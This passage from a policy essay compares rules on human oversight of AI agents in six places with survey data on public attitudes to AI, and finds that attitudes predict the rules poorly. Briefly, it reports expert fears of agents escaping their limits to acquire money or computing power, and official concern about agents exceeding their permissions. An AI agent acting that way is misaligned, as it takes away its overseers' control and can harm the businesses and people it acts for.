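None of these AI rules legally requires anyone to approve the payment. China's guidelines leave the most room for interpretation. The furniture maker could let the agent pay bills under 500 euros on its own, require authorisation for larger ones, and let only its staff change a supplier's bank details. Or it could authorise the agent once, in January, to pay every invoice that matches an order. The guidelines don't rule out either arrangement.

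They don't treat paying bills as especially dangerous either. They list bill payment among the consumer services that agents should improve, and "compliant payments" among the technologies that agents will need to work together. An agent in the furniture maker's accounts department would probably fall under the light rules for office work, but the same software in a bank might need to be registered and tested.

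If a person has to confirm an agent's payment, the reason may be a law that isn't about AI. EU payment law requires banks to check the payer's identity for many electronic payments, often by sending a request to a phone. Exceptions include payments to trusted payees and payments through some secure systems that companies use. If a furniture maker's bank applies one of these exceptions, its agent could pay without any human step. Otherwise, someone might have to approve each payment on a phone.

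A small change to the agent's task brings in much stricter rules. Suppose the supplier is a self-employed carpenter, and a lender's agent decides whether to give her a loan. The EU would class the agent as high-risk because it judges a person's creditworthiness, and from December 2027 someone would have to be able to overrule it and switch it off. South Korea's law also covers loan screening and requires human supervision, and Chinese regulators might well treat lending as sensitive.

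Even then, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may help the carpenter more, because it lets a person challenge certain serious decisions that software makes entirely on its own and ask for a human to review them.

An agent that decides on loans and one that pays invoices could have the same autonomy, with no approval step in either case. European and Korean law treats them differently because a refused loan can do more harm to an individual than a paid invoice. This leaves businesses less protected. An agent able to empty a company's bank account could fall outside Article 14, while one that recommends 200-euro loans to individuals would not.

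### Rules and attitudes side by side

If governments followed public attitudes, the places where people are most reluctant to use autonomous AI would have the strictest rules. This table shows the rules alongside EY's groups, which range from Pioneer (keenest on AI) to Lagging.

| Place | EY's group | Main rule on human oversight | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Pioneer | The user has the final say over the agent | Policy document |
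| South Korea | Pioneer | People must supervise high-impact AI | Binding, with a grace period on fines |
| Singapore | Transitional | Approval at checkpoints | Voluntary |
| United States | Transitional | No federal rule on agents | None |
| EU | Five members Transitional, two Lagging | People must be able to override and stop high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 |
| Japan | Lagging | Consider human judgment at suitable points | Voluntary |

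The prediction fits the evidence poorly. Japan is the only one of the six clearly in the "Lagging" group, yet its rules are among the lightest. South Korea is a "Pioneer" but has a binding law. China's public is among the most enthusiastic about AI, but its guidelines emphasize user control more than Japan's law does.

The six places can be roughly compared in 15 pairs. If the EU counts as Transitional, 11 of those pairs combine places from different EY groups. In six of the 11, both places or neither have a binding AI law on human oversight. In the other five, only one place has such a law. It is the keener place in four pairs and the more cautious place in one (the EU compared with China).

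The number of pairs that fit the prediction depends on what counts as a rule. China's data-protection law also gives people a right to refuse some important decisions made by software alone. If that right were enough to class China's rules as binding, the prediction would fail in seven pairs and hold in none. Ranking the documents by how directly they address agents would change the order again, because Singapore and China have each written one entirely about agents. Japan still wouldn't have the strictest rules, although its public's caution would lead us to expect them.

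EY's groups may also measure the wrong attitude, because people can be keen to use agents and still want to control them. Most mainland Chinese respondents in Blackbox's consumer survey wanted to approve an AI's actions in advance. By that measure, China's emphasis on user control fits public opinion well.

But this can't explain why the rules differ, because in surveys, people in different countries are about equally likely to want to be asked first. If governments simply wrote that preference into law, all six places would have an approval rule, but none has a binding one for ordinary agents.

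Public caution could also affect the rules less directly, by leading a government to pass a law but not a strict one. In its outline of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's Cabinet Office cited public anxiety about AI and the country's slow progress in developing and using it as reasons for the law. The government responded with light rules that it hoped would encourage people to use AI.

Rules may also change attitudes. An official at China's industry ministry told Xinhua that the notice on agent phones would increase trust in the phones' agents and encourage people to buy the phones. If the official is right, good rules would make people more willing to delegate, and a survey a year later could find high willingness in a country with firm rules. Someone who saw only that survey might conclude that people demand regulation because they are enthusiastic about agents.

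### Other reasons for the differences

Governments tend to regulate AI the way they regulate other things. The AI Act resembles the EU's product-safety laws, which make manufacturers meet design requirements before selling a lift or a toy. Japanese ministries have long relied on guidance that companies follow without being legally required to. Singapore published its first voluntary AI framework in 2019, years before agents like OpenClaw. In China, ministries often issue a policy document first and turn parts of it into law later.

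Legal tradition explains Japan's approach well, while public attitudes predict the wrong result there. It works less well for South Korea, which chose a binding law even though its legal system has a lot in common with Japan's. Legal tradition also explains a rule's form better than its content. For example, Singapore's habit of writing voluntary frameworks doesn't explain why its framework for AI agents recommends approval before payments.

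**Industrial policy.** The Cyberspace Administration's official explanation of the guidelines relies heavily on economic goals, including the 70 percent adoption target for 2027. The State Council set that target in August 2025 as part of AI Plus, nine months before the guidelines, so it could already have influenced the Chinese companies that answered the Japanese ministry's survey in early 2026. None of the official's five answers in the explanation mentions public demand for approval steps.

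Economic goals also help to explain the 16-month delay to Article 14. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the amendments were discussed in terms of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues that the delay mostly gave the EU more time. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. There is no sign that Europeans became more relaxed about AI in the summer of 2026.

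However, all six governments want their companies to use more AI. This shared goal, like the public's wish for approval, can't by itself explain why Korea has a binding law and Japan doesn't. It better explains changes over time, such as the EU postponing duties it had already passed.

China's guidelines came two months after its government warned officials and banks about the security risks of OpenClaw. The official explanation of the guidelines names the same kinds of risk: leaks of private data, agents exceeding their permissions and loss of control over their behaviour. The authorities had also just blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and this suggests that they considered the technology strategically important. These events may have influenced what the guidelines contain, but they are unlikely to be the only reason the guidelines exist, since the AI Plus policy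 was already calling for wider use of agents in 2025.

Chinese and American specialists also seem to worry about different dangers. Geopolitechs reports that many American experts fear agents that escape their limits and acquire money or computing power. Many Chinese experts reply that people can still set spending ceilings, restrict access and shut the system down. That view favours the approach Geopolitechs calls "deploy first, govern along the way". But American experts' greater worry about loss of control has not led to a federal rule on agents, so expert opinion predicts the law no better than public opinion does.

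**Political system.** Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more. Japan and South Korea are both democracies, but the one whose public accepts AI more has the stricter rules, which is not what one would expect if democracies followed public opinion closely. Among the six, the democracies range from the EU, with its large fines, to the United States, which has no federal rule.

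China's political system may matter more for who controls agents. Under the guidelines, the user has the final say over an agent, but regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors. Agents' behaviour should also match "mainstream societal values". A Chinese user could be free to overrule her agent but unable to use it for a purpose the regulator hasn't allowed.

Regulators read each other's rules and seem to borrow from them. South Korea's "high-impact" uses overlap with the EU's "high-risk" ones, and Geopolitechs compares China's clause on final decisions with European debates about "meaningful human control". The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as a way for Europe to play a leading role globally, so the EU would presumably welcome imitation.

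Data-protection law is a clearer example. People in the EU have had a right to challenge decisions that software makes alone since 2018. China adopted a similar right in 2021, and South Korea's took effect in 2024. The three publics feel differently about AI, yet their legal protections are closely related. Lawmakers more likely copied existing laws than responded to three separate shifts in public opinion, although they may also have found similar answers to similar problems.

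Laws are also harder to compare when one country borrows from another. If Korean lawmakers took ideas from the EU, the two laws are not independent, and treating them as separate would count some of the same evidence twice.

### What six places can show

These six cases are enough to reject the claim that strict rules always follow from a cautious public and loose rules from an enthusiastic one, because Japan's public is cautious but its rules are not strict, and South Korea's public is enthusiastic but its rules are not loose.

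They can't show whether there is a weaker tendency. Two of the six places have binding AI laws on human oversight, and there are

$$\binom{6}{2} = 15$$

ways to choose two places from six. Even if the two most cautious publics had been exactly the two with binding laws, this would have happened by chance one time in 15. Statisticians usually want odds of less than one in 20 before they take a pattern seriously. The actual pattern is a poor match, but with so few cases, a poor match could also appear by chance if attitudes had a modest influence.

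Six cases are also too few to separate the other explanations from one another. China and Japan differ in legal tradition, industrial plans, security concerns and political system. Any of these, or several together, could explain why China issued detailed guidelines on agents while Japan passed a short law to promote AI.

The count also depends on which places are included. Taiwan, India and Brazil could each change it, and the EU counts as one place although it has 27 member countries. EY put Finland and Sweden in its "Lagging" group and Italy and Germany in its "Transitional" group, but Article 14 will apply in all four from the same day. The rule will be the same whatever each country's public thinks, although public attitudes might affect how strictly national authorities enforce it.

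American states offer more cases and fewer competing explanations. They share a federal government, a language and most of their payment systems, but they write their own laws on automated decisions. Researchers could poll residents on whether an agent should be able to spend money without asking, then see which states pass approval rules over the following years. Polling first would matter because an existing rule may partly shape residents' answers by already protecting them.
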